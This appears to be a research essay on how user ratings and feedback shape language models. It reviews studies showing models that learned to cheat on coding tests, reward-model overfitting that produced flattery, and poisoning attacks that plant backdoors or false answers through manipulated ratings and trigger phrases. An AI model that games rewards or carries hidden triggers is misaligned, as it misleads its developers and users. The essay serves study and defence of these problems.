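Results like these have led many researchers to think that post-training mostly selects among things a model can already do. Chu and colleagues trace one version of this view to LIMA, a 2023 study in which SFT taught the model a format for its answers while pretraining supplied the abilities. If this view is right, a complaint about a summary can make the model use its short style more often but cannot teach it anything about tenancy law.

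Much of the evidence on reinforcement learning supports this. The distribution $q$ above contains only answers that the original model could give. Chu's model learned nothing without SFT, and Lin's team gave their models a brief round of SFT before reinforcement learning because the models almost never earned a reward without it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model solved as many MATH problems in 256 attempts as any of the trained ones. Training on an arithmetic game can nearly triple a model's score on competition mathematics, so the model presumably had the mathematical ability beforehand.

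The best evidence on the other side is that some models improved a lot from a low start. Llama did so on logic puzzles in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and Chu's model did so in unfamiliar cities. Chu's model also got better at recognising the cards in the images, although nobody had rewarded that separately.

Neither kind of evidence settles the question, because a rare ability is hard to tell from a missing one. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, 256 attempts will include a success only 23 per cent of the time. Long tasks make the two even harder to tell apart. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90 per cent of the time finishes the whole task 12 per cent of the time, but at 98 per cent per step it finishes 67 per cent of the time. Training that only makes the model choose steps it already preferred can therefore look to a user like a new ability.

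Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model to write things it otherwise wouldn't. Golechha and colleagues used this deliberately, training models on about 70,000 invented documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. All four models learned the information, and two then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, though no prompt mentioned that cheating was possible. I therefore think the claim that training is limited to what the model would write anyway is roughly right about ratings and rewards, at the level of single steps, but wrong about corrections that a developer turns into text for the model to imitate.

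### What seems to govern the spread

The experiments on renamed moves and poisoned recipes both suggest that a model learns to depend on whatever differs between training examples and to ignore whatever stays the same. When the names of the moves never changed, Lin's model ignored them. When every example was insecure code, nothing tied the bad behaviour to code, and it appeared everywhere. Once the data also included harmless chat, the code format separated bad examples from good ones, and the bad behaviour became tied to that format. This is my reading of separate studies, and no single experiment has tested it across all of them.

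How far a behaviour spreads also depends on what the training context implies about it. When Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class about security, the broad misalignment disappeared from their tests. They suggest that the model learns from the apparent intention behind an answer as well as its content, and code with a hidden flaw looks malicious unless somebody requested the flaw.

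Developers have turned this idea into a technique called inoculation prompting. They add a statement to the training prompts that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable, such as permission to cheat on a coding task, and leave it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues found that this stops the behaviour on ordinary questions, but the statement becomes a trigger for it. Harmless statements of a similar form also trigger it, as do some with the opposite meaning. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version of the insecure code also gave misaligned answers when the test prompts mentioned education. The implied intention seems to affect where the behaviour appears more than whether the model learns it. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with reasoning, reduced the triggers' effect but did not eliminate it.

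Finally, changes seem to spread most easily towards behaviour the model is already close to. In Hou's experiment, solutions from a close relative of the model transferred better than solutions from a larger, stronger one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on a test question before narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Some of the pattern of spread is therefore present before the feedback arrives. The training also shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar directions.

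Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three rival explanations: training strengthens a hostile character already latent in the model, the model infers an intention from the data, or the training process itself is the cause. The studies behind these explanations use different models and data, so nobody has yet been able to test them against each other.

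From this evidence, we can only guess how far feedback on the tenancy summaries would spread. Every chatbot can already write briefly, so a preference for brevity should spread easily, probably to medical reports and possibly to recipes. To keep the recipes complete, the developer should include requests for which raters preferred the longer answer.

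## Experiments on how much one person's feedback can move a model

Most people who press thumbs-down on a tenancy summary do it only once, but a determined user could rate hundreds of answers to push the model in one direction. In both cases, the effect depends more on how much of the developer's feedback is about the same question than on the total amount.

### One vote among ten or a thousand

Suppose 60 per cent of the people a developer has polled so far prefer answer A to answer B. One person then adds votes for B. The score gap in the table is A's score minus B's in a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes alone.

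| Votes so far (A to B) | Votes added for B | A's share afterwards | Score gap before | Score gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 400 | 1 | 59.9% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 6 to 4 | 1 | 54.5% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 12 to 8 | 100 | 10.0% | 0.41 | −2.20 |

One vote more than halves A's lead when there are ten votes, but hardly changes it when there are a thousand. The hundred votes make A look far worse than B, even if the first twenty votes came from twenty different people, most of whom preferred A.

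A real reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a vote against one long summary can also lower the scores of other long summaries, and other people's votes on those summaries affect the score of this one. The table is only a guide because the model does not keep a separate count for each pair of answers. Most such counts would hold a single vote, since hardly any two users submit the same tenancy agreement. A complaint about length is weighed against a great many other judgements of long and short answers, but there may be almost none to weigh against a complaint about how the model explains an obscure clause.

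### Votes that decide a close contest

A few votes can change a ranking based on thousands if the models' scores are close. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In a ranking based on experts' comparisons of answers to MT-Bench's questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

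Two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied at the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. The second-placed version had lost one comparison to the model ranked 43rd and another to the model ranked 45th. Removing those two comparisons moved it into first place. Upsets like these affect the ranking most, just as the pairs a reward model gets wrong affect its training most.

Huang's team searched for the votes with the greatest effect, so removing two at random would almost certainly change nothing. Anyone trying to shift a ranking would have to add votes, since users can't delete other people's. The team cites an earlier study in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

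A few clicks could also decide the outcome of a trial release if the developer compares two versions of a chatbot by their thumbs-up rates and those rates are nearly equal.

### Estimating what one comparison did

To find out what one comparison did to a reward model, researchers could train the model again without it. But training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data usually give slightly different models. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples on its own from the training data of GPT2-small, a very small language model by current standards. To average out the noise, it repeated every run with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. *RL-IF* (2026) reports a similar problem in reinforcement learning for simulated robots, where removing one record often makes a negligible difference to the final policy,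 while results vary substantially between retraining runs.

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without any retraining. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. They start with a validation set, a small collection of comparisons whose labels they trust, and estimate how each training comparison affected the model's loss on that set. For training comparison $i$, the influence is

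$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta^*), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla^2_\theta\, \ell_j(\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the trained weights, $\ell_i$ is the loss on comparison $i$, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the validation set and $n$ is the number of training comparisons. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell_i$ gives the direction and strength of the comparison's pull on the weights. The Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the training loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives an estimated shift in the weights, and the validation gradient converts this shift into a change in the validation loss. Removing the comparison should change that loss by about $-\mathcal{I}_i/n$, so a positive influence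 means that the comparison made the model worse on the validation set.

In the vote-counting example, the score gap is the model's only weight. When A has 60 per cent of the votes, one more vote for B pulls on the gap with a strength of 0.6, and the curvature is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The estimated shift in the gap is therefore $-0.6/(0.24\,n)$, or $-2.5/n$.

| New votes for B | Estimated change in the gap | True change |
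|---|---|---|
| 1, added to 1,000 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 |
| 1, added to 10 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| 100, added to 20 | −12.5 | −2.6 |

The estimate relies on the pull and the curvature staying the same as the weights change. It is therefore very accurate for an ordinary user who casts one vote among a thousand, but badly wrong for a determined user who adds a hundred votes to twenty.

The formula also implies that the effect of one vote depends more on the amount of related feedback than on the total. Dividing by $n$ cancels the $1/n$ in $H$, leaving the summed curvature from all the comparisons. Each comparison adds curvature only in the directions that affect its own scores. If a million judgements of recipes depended on different weights from the judgements of tenancy summaries, they would not reduce the effect of one vote on a tenancy summary. In a real model the two sets of weights overlap,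 so the recipe judgements would reduce it somewhat.

### Tests on reward models

Min's team trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, adjusting 42 million weights. The full Hessian would have had almost two thousand trillion entries, so they used an approximation and compressed each comparison's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. For a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11 hours, and computing all the influences then took about a minute and a half.

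To test the method, the team planted biased labels among 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset of conversations. In one version, they flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer answers. In another, they flipped 4.17 per cent to favour answers that flattered the user or agreed too readily. They paired each version with a validation set that should make the biased labels stand out as harmful. The first set had 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, and the second had 171 in which it was helpful and free of flattery.

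The influence scores ranked a random flipped comparison as more harmful than a random unflipped one 80 per cent of the time for length and 71 per cent for flattery. Other scoring methods, such as using the reward model's own confidence, were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The team also applied the method to the original labels. Human reviewers judged that, of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores, 47 were mislabelled, 38 were labelled correctly and 15 were ties. They judged that 13 of 100 comparisons chosen at random were mislabelled. A developer who deleted everything the method flagged would therefore lose many good judgements.

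The results depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough when they resembled the training data, but the success rate fell to 62 per cent when they came from a different dataset. The validation set also determines whose feedback counts as harmful. If it favours short answers, someone who sincerely prefers long ones will look like a careless labeller.

A method can detect bad labels without accurately estimating how much each one matters. Min and colleagues did not compare their estimates with exact ones, which they consider infeasible to compute for large models. Accuracy improved when they corrected some of the most harmful labels and retrained, but they measured it on the same kind of validation set they had used to choose the labels.

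In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) used separate test data and found a much smaller benefit. They trained a reward model with a billion weights on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the tenth of the comparisons scored as most harmful raised accuracy by at most 1.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. If removing about 850 apparently harmful comparisons makes so little difference, a typical one must have a tiny effect on overall accuracy. However, they gave the reward model the summaries without the original texts, which probably limited what it could learn from any comparison.

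The theory behind influence functions also fits neural networks poorly. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, with positive curvature in every direction, but real training usually stops earlier. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the estimates are comparatively inaccurate in models with very many weights, and proposes a correction.

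Sindlinger's team tested influence functions by training small language models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular fact or type of grammar. They then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences when the model used the fact or grammar. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or grammar. Influence scores are therefore useful for deciding which feedback to inspect, but they do not reliably measure how far one person has moved a model.

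### A user who sets out to change the model

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied what a user could achieve with only prompts and ratings, without writing the model's answers or editing its training data. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false or harmful answer, then gives those answers a thumbs-up and the good ones a thumbs-down. The developer later trains on the ratings. The researchers then tested whether the model gave the bad answer to ordinary questions from other people.

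The experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and trained it mainly with KTO, a method that can use ratings of single answers. Most tests used 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. The table gives the rate of bad answers after training.

| What the poisoned ratings promoted | Poisoned items | Test | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 51–65% |
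| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 53% |
| Invented facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open question | 60% |

The ratings increased how often the model chose the false claim about the animal from 5 per cent to 51 per cent. Guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent, so the model had stopped rejecting the falsehood but did not yet favour it. The rate reached 65 per cent when the rated prompts were more like the questions other people would ask. The result for false news is well above guessing, although the model already chose the false headlines 34 per cent of the time before training.

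False facts were much harder to plant in answers to open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. Even with 2,000 poisoned items among 5,000, the model answered questions about the animal and the news much as it had before. The 16 per cent comes from a preliminary experiment in which half the feedback was poisoned.

Insecure code was easier to promote. Two hundred poisoned ratings favouring code that left out a routine security check were enough to make the model write such code in 60 per cent of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than making it assert a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. This fits the evidence in the previous section that the effects of training spread most easily to behaviour a model is already close to.

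A user limited to prompts and ratings had much less influence than someone who could add to the training data directly. When the researchers put false answers to ordinary questions straight into that data, again as 10 per cent of the items, the model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93 per cent of open answers.

The effect was also smaller with DPO. The paper reports 11 per cent for multiple-choice tests and 5 per cent for open answers, and describes the result as comparable to KTO. It is unclear whether the 11 per cent is the final rate or the increase, but either would be far below the 51 to 65 per cent with KTO. The vulnerability therefore seems to depend considerably on the training method, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

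A script assembled the feedback and assigned the ratings, and nobody ran the whole attack against a working chatbot. In a separate test of whether models would produce the bad answers when prompted, Qwen2.5-7B did so in about 47 per cent of attempts. At that rate, a user would need about 430 conversations to collect 200 bad answers, which is tedious but possible for one person.

The results also come from models with about 7 billion weights, trained without the caps and filters that companies can apply to user feedback. The researchers acknowledge that they could not evaluate the safeguards in commercial systems. But the poisoned models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who looked only at standard benchmarks could miss the change.

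### Why more data gives little protection

In Hillel's experiments, large numbers of ordinary ratings mostly didn't cancel the effect of a few poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned items about false news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time.

The vote-counting example helps to explain this. The ordinary feedback came from a general dataset that probably contained almost nothing about the same headlines, so the count on that question was about 100 to 0, however many ratings the dataset held on other subjects. Hillel and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to the poisoned examples all pushing the weights the same way, while most ordinary examples push in unrelated directions. They varied the overall amount of ordinary feedback, so it remains unknown how many honest ratings of the same headlines would cancel the effect.

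In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in pretraining, on a much larger scale. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed in documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, every model learned to write gibberish after the phrase. The largest model had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

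In supervised fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. The attack needed a similar number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

These attacks are easier than changing a model's ordinary behaviour because no clean document contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poisoned examples. The attacker also writes the training text, which Hillel's user cannot do. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive realistic post-training. Their results therefore do not show that 250 thumbs-downs could change a commercial chatbot.

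Attacks on preference data have also succeeded by altering a small share of it. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and another that manipulated a model by flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels. In a dataset of a million pairs, that would be 5,000 and 3,000 pairs, which is a lot for one person to supply by hand. Fewer might be enough if the number of altered pairs matters more than their share of the dataset, but these studies do not show that.

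By contrast, a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), found that misleading RLHF on a fixed dataset may require adding many poisoned preferences. This may be compatible with the backdoor results, because a backdoor affects only prompts with a rare trigger, whereas changing a model's general behaviour means outweighing honest feedback on the same kinds of prompt.

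### Defences

The simplest defence is to limit how much each person counts. In the vote-counting example, suppose the first twenty votes came from twenty people. If the person who voted a hundred times counts only once, A gets 12 of 21 votes, or 57 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. This fails if that person can open a hundred accounts. Huang and colleagues mention three proposed defences for public rankings: authentication, limits on how fast people can vote, and detection of malicious votes. All three could also help protect training data.

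Taking a median instead of a mean also limits the effect of extreme feedback. If five people want summaries of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 sentences, both the mean and the median are 3. A sixth person who asks for 100 raises the mean to about 19 but the median only to 3.5. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a version of this for RLHF that estimates each labeler's preferences separately and takes a median for each feature of the answers. The paper proves this is approximately strategyproof, meaning labelers have little to gain by misreporting what they want.

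*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) analyses a simpler scheme that takes the median of the labelers' answers to each prompt. Labelers with unusual views can gain by lying under this scheme, however, because their honest answer would never be the median. Estimating each person's preferences separately also takes many ratings per person, and most users give few.

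Developers can also try to remove suspicious feedback before training. *SAFER* lists several methods that filter preference data, but warns that they usually rely on overall statistics and may overlook valuable but unusual judgements. Poisoned feedback can look normal, too. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors based on reward scores against an attack on reward models for image generators. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of clean pairs, the detectors caught at most 8.6 per cent of the poisoned ones. At those rates, filtering 10,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, would catch about 17 poisoned ratings and flag 490 honest ones.

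A more reliable approach is to keep user ratings out of the reward altogether. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks results such as calculations, uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. It notes an exception for decentralised training, where untrusted computers write some of the answers. Developers still need people's judgements to learn things a program cannot check, such as whether a tenant found a summary clear.

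## What companies do with users' ratings

Users cannot see what happens to their ratings, but published documents partly explain it. Chatbot companies set out in their privacy pages what they may do with ratings. Engineers at Meta and at Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own AI models, have described what they did with large numbers of user reactions.

### What a rating permits

By default, OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", but if they then rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. In the tenant's case, that could include the whole agreement pasted several messages earlier, with names and an address. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* mentions steps to reduce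 the personal information in training data but does not describe them.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* contains a similar exception for the company's chatbot, Claude. The exception is older than Anthropic's present rule for ordinary chats. An earlier version of its terms ruled out training on users' private material unless they had given feedback on it or a safety review had flagged it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that since September 2025 Anthropic has trained on chats unless people turn the setting off. Before then, it did so only if they turned it on.

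Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has the widest exception. If a user has turned off the Keep Activity setting and then sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps in them. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copied it into the chat.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
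|---|---|---|---|
| What a rating lets the company use when training is off | The entire conversation | The entire conversation | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
| Storage of unrated chats when training is off | Saved chats stay in the user's history | 30-day retention period | 72 hours |
| Storage of rated conversations | No period given | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years, once reviewed |

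For someone who has opted out, rating one response in Claude or Gemini can therefore extend storage from days to years. Both companies separate the stored feedback from the user's account. Anthropic says it also does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

People can also open a temporary or incognito chat, which all three companies exclude from training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages on training don't cover which rule applies when someone rates such a chat.

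If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic will not use it to train future models, but the data stays in training runs already in progress and in models that have finished training.

The rules for businesses are stricter. OpenAI does not train on business or API data by default, and an organisation has to enable feedback sharing before its members can send a thumbs-down from the API's test page. Anthropic may train on conversations that its commercial customers have rated.

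These pages mostly describe what a company may do, with little detail on what it actually does. Google gives the most detail. Its reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. A reviewer could write the two-sentence summary that the tenant wanted, but Google does not explain whether it trains its models to imitate such rewrites or uses them in some other way.

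### Who presses the buttons

The people who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Three-quarters had used the thumbs buttons, 63 per cent had judged a regenerated answer against the original, and 29 per cent had written a comment. Just over half of those who used the thumbs said they did so at least every second time they used ChatGPT.

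These rates are far too high for users in general. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through AI forums, their own social media accounts, and a paid survey site where they first asked people whether they had submitted feedback. Over three-quarters of respondents were under 35, 63 per cent were men, and 41 per cent had used AI or data-science tools in more than a basic way before ChatGPT. The answers are also self-reported.

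Within the sample, daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 people who had never used any of the three features, the most common reason was that they had not noticed them. If the same pattern holds more widely, ratings over-represent frequent and technically minded users.

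People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, report how the system handled their task or point out a fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this partly to the interface's design, which collects quick verdicts from individuals and gives them no way to discuss an answer with others or change a rating later. By May 2024, ChatGPT also sometimes asked users to choose between two answers, which produces a preference pair without an annotator.

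### A model that predicts hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta's engineers trained Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, on users' heart reactions. Users can press and hold one of the chatbot's messages to leave a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one.

The team chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For the same increase in thumbs-ups, the odds were 5 per cent higher, and for thumbs-downs they were 7 per cent lower. These are correlations, and someone may both give hearts and come back because they already like chatbots.

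Han and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion weights to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used a million conversations, 100,000 of which had hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, Meta would need about 100 million messages to collect that many. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so most of the negative examples were replies that users had not reacted to.

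The predictor was good at forecasting hearts. In 85 per cent of comparisons from later conversations, it ranked a reply that had received a heart above one that had not. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tested on users, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

The team next used the predictor as a reward. They trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), varying only the weight on predicted hearts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training used the highest-scoring one. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

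| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The increases are large in relative terms because hearts are rare. The rate rose from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is much less certain than the larger one, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million.

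Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only the differences between scores matter. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that the helpfulness model gives the original chatbot's answer about a 56 per cent chance of being preferred to that of the most heavily trained version. The rate of safety violations also rose slightly, from 11.4 per cent to just under 13.

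The hearts mainly rewarded a cheerful tone and farewells. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Kongsilp's simulated shop assistant learned from polite farewells in a similar way, but the hearts came from real people.

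The predictor was also poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where tone matters more than facts. Han and colleagues concluded that the predictor was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

The lack of pairs seems to have been a smaller problem. The team took a public dataset of preference pairs and kept one answer from each, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3 per cent less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But the labels had come from direct comparisons, so they were cleaner than hearts.

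### User signals in a social chatbot

Other engineers at Meta relied much less on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was to get people to use the characters more. The main reward came from a 70-billion-weight reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies.

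Many of the prompts came from live conversations. The team filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and capped each character at 3 per cent of the conversations. This cap stops a few popular characters from dominating what the model learns. It does not directly limit how much one person can contribute, and Nie and colleagues list no cap per user. Removing near-duplicates may partly limit each person's contribution, since someone who sends the same prompt a hundred times would leave only a few copies.

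The team trained smaller models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. They kept only the predictors for continuing and thumbs-up, and used them only to select training examples. For each logged prompt, a model wrote several replies. The team ranked these by the predictors' scores and added the top reply to the fine-tuning data if its score was high enough.

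A user's thumbs-up therefore had only an indirect effect. It helped to train a predictor that helped to rank new replies to other people's prompts, and the next model learned to imitate the top-ranked replies. In this final scheme, a thumbs-down did not influence the next model in this way. But Nie's team did look for failures in live conversations and correct them. When the characters kept answering Hindi speakers in English, the engineers built fine-tuning examples and preference pairs from those failures. They also collected extra pairs to correct the reward model, which had favoured English replies. The failure rate on a set of hard cases fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent.

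Nie and colleagues give four reasons for not using the predictors as direct rewards:

- Users rarely press thumbs-up on a clarifying question but often do so on the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where people and chatbots exchange compliments, so the predictor favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can therefore score well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the reply.
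- A user who is already pleased may rate the next reply well whatever its quality.

The first reason suggests that a model trained on thumbs-ups would be less likely to ask which clause the tenant means when the tenant asks a vague question about leaving early. The second reason matches what Han's team saw with hearts.

### Version 12

Meta released eight of the versions after the public launch in July 2024 and compared each with the previous one in a week-long test on randomly chosen users. Seven increased both of Meta's engagement measures, breadth (the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the characters at all) and depth (the amount of engagement among those who did). The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in breadth and, for another version, 19.4 per cent in depth.

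Image generation also contributed to the gains. Letting the characters produce images on request raised breadth by 1.7 per cent in one test, and letting them offer images unprompted was a major part of the next version's gain. Nie and colleagues also ran live tests of different training prompts and loss functions, but they describe no test comparing results with and without the user-signal predictors. It is therefore unknown how much users' reactions contributed to the gains.

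One of those tests supports the first section's point about old data. The team trained the same model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts gave 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. The test covered old prompts rather than old ratings, but the reason is probably similar, because people's messages depend partly on how the previous version replied.

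Version 12 was the exception. When Meta released it, breadth hardly changed (up 0.05 per cent) and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Before a release, the team had its reward models compare the new version's replies with the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent on prompts from users, its best score, but only 43.7 per cent on prompts from internal testers.

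Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the reward model, whose scores were unreliable for the unfamiliar replies the policy had learned to write. They also noticed a jump in emojis and changed the annotators' guidelines afterwards. But emojis had already increased in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2 per cent, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning and aims for about 60. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The exact limit is based on a single failure, so other developers may find the gap between the two sets of prompts a more useful warning sign.

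The emojis also had a source outside the reward. In one experiment, Nie's team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so they could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy tends to copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation, and training strengthened that tendency. A developer who sees a new behaviour after training on feedback should check the prompts as well as the ratings.

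### Reward models that go out of date

Nie and colleagues retrained their reward model as new batches of annotations arrived. The table gives its accuracy on comparisons that annotators made while chatting with a character, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Data used to train the reward model | Tested on September 2024 | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
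| Up to October | 63.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| Up to November | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| Up to December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

Each reward model did little better than guessing on later batches. Accuracy on each batch rose by more than ten points once the team included that batch in training, and accuracy on earlier batches stayed about the same or rose. The drop on later batches was smaller but still large for comparisons of replies to stored conversations, where the September model scored 72.5 per cent on its own batch and 56 to 58 per cent on later ones.

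The team attributes the drop to changes in the conversations, which is plausible because the chatbot and its features changed between batches. The model may also have relied on stylistic shortcuts like those in Verhoeven's experiments, which stop working when the chatbot's style changes. Nie's table cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the September model would have been almost useless for judging December's chats, so a developer who wants to benefit from users' reactions has to keep collecting them.

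Disagreement between annotators did much less harm. Three people judged each pair in one set of user conversations. The team trained one reward model on only the pairs where all three agreed, and another on all the pairs, using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each. Training on the full set worked about as well despite the noisier labels. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the first model scored 70.9 per cent and the second 71.0, compared with 66.8 for a model without this training.

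Noisy votes were much less useful for measuring progress. On test pairs with one random label, accuracy rose only from 59.0 to 60.2 per cent with the second method and not at all with the first. A company that measured its reward model against single votes could miss most of the improvement.

### Training on programmers' reactions

Cursor trains on users' reactions much more directly and quickly. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

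$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The policy therefore gets the most reward by showing a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25 per cent. Rejections train it when to show nothing as well as what to write. A chatbot normally has to answer, so a thumbs-down on the tenancy summary cannot train it to show nothing.

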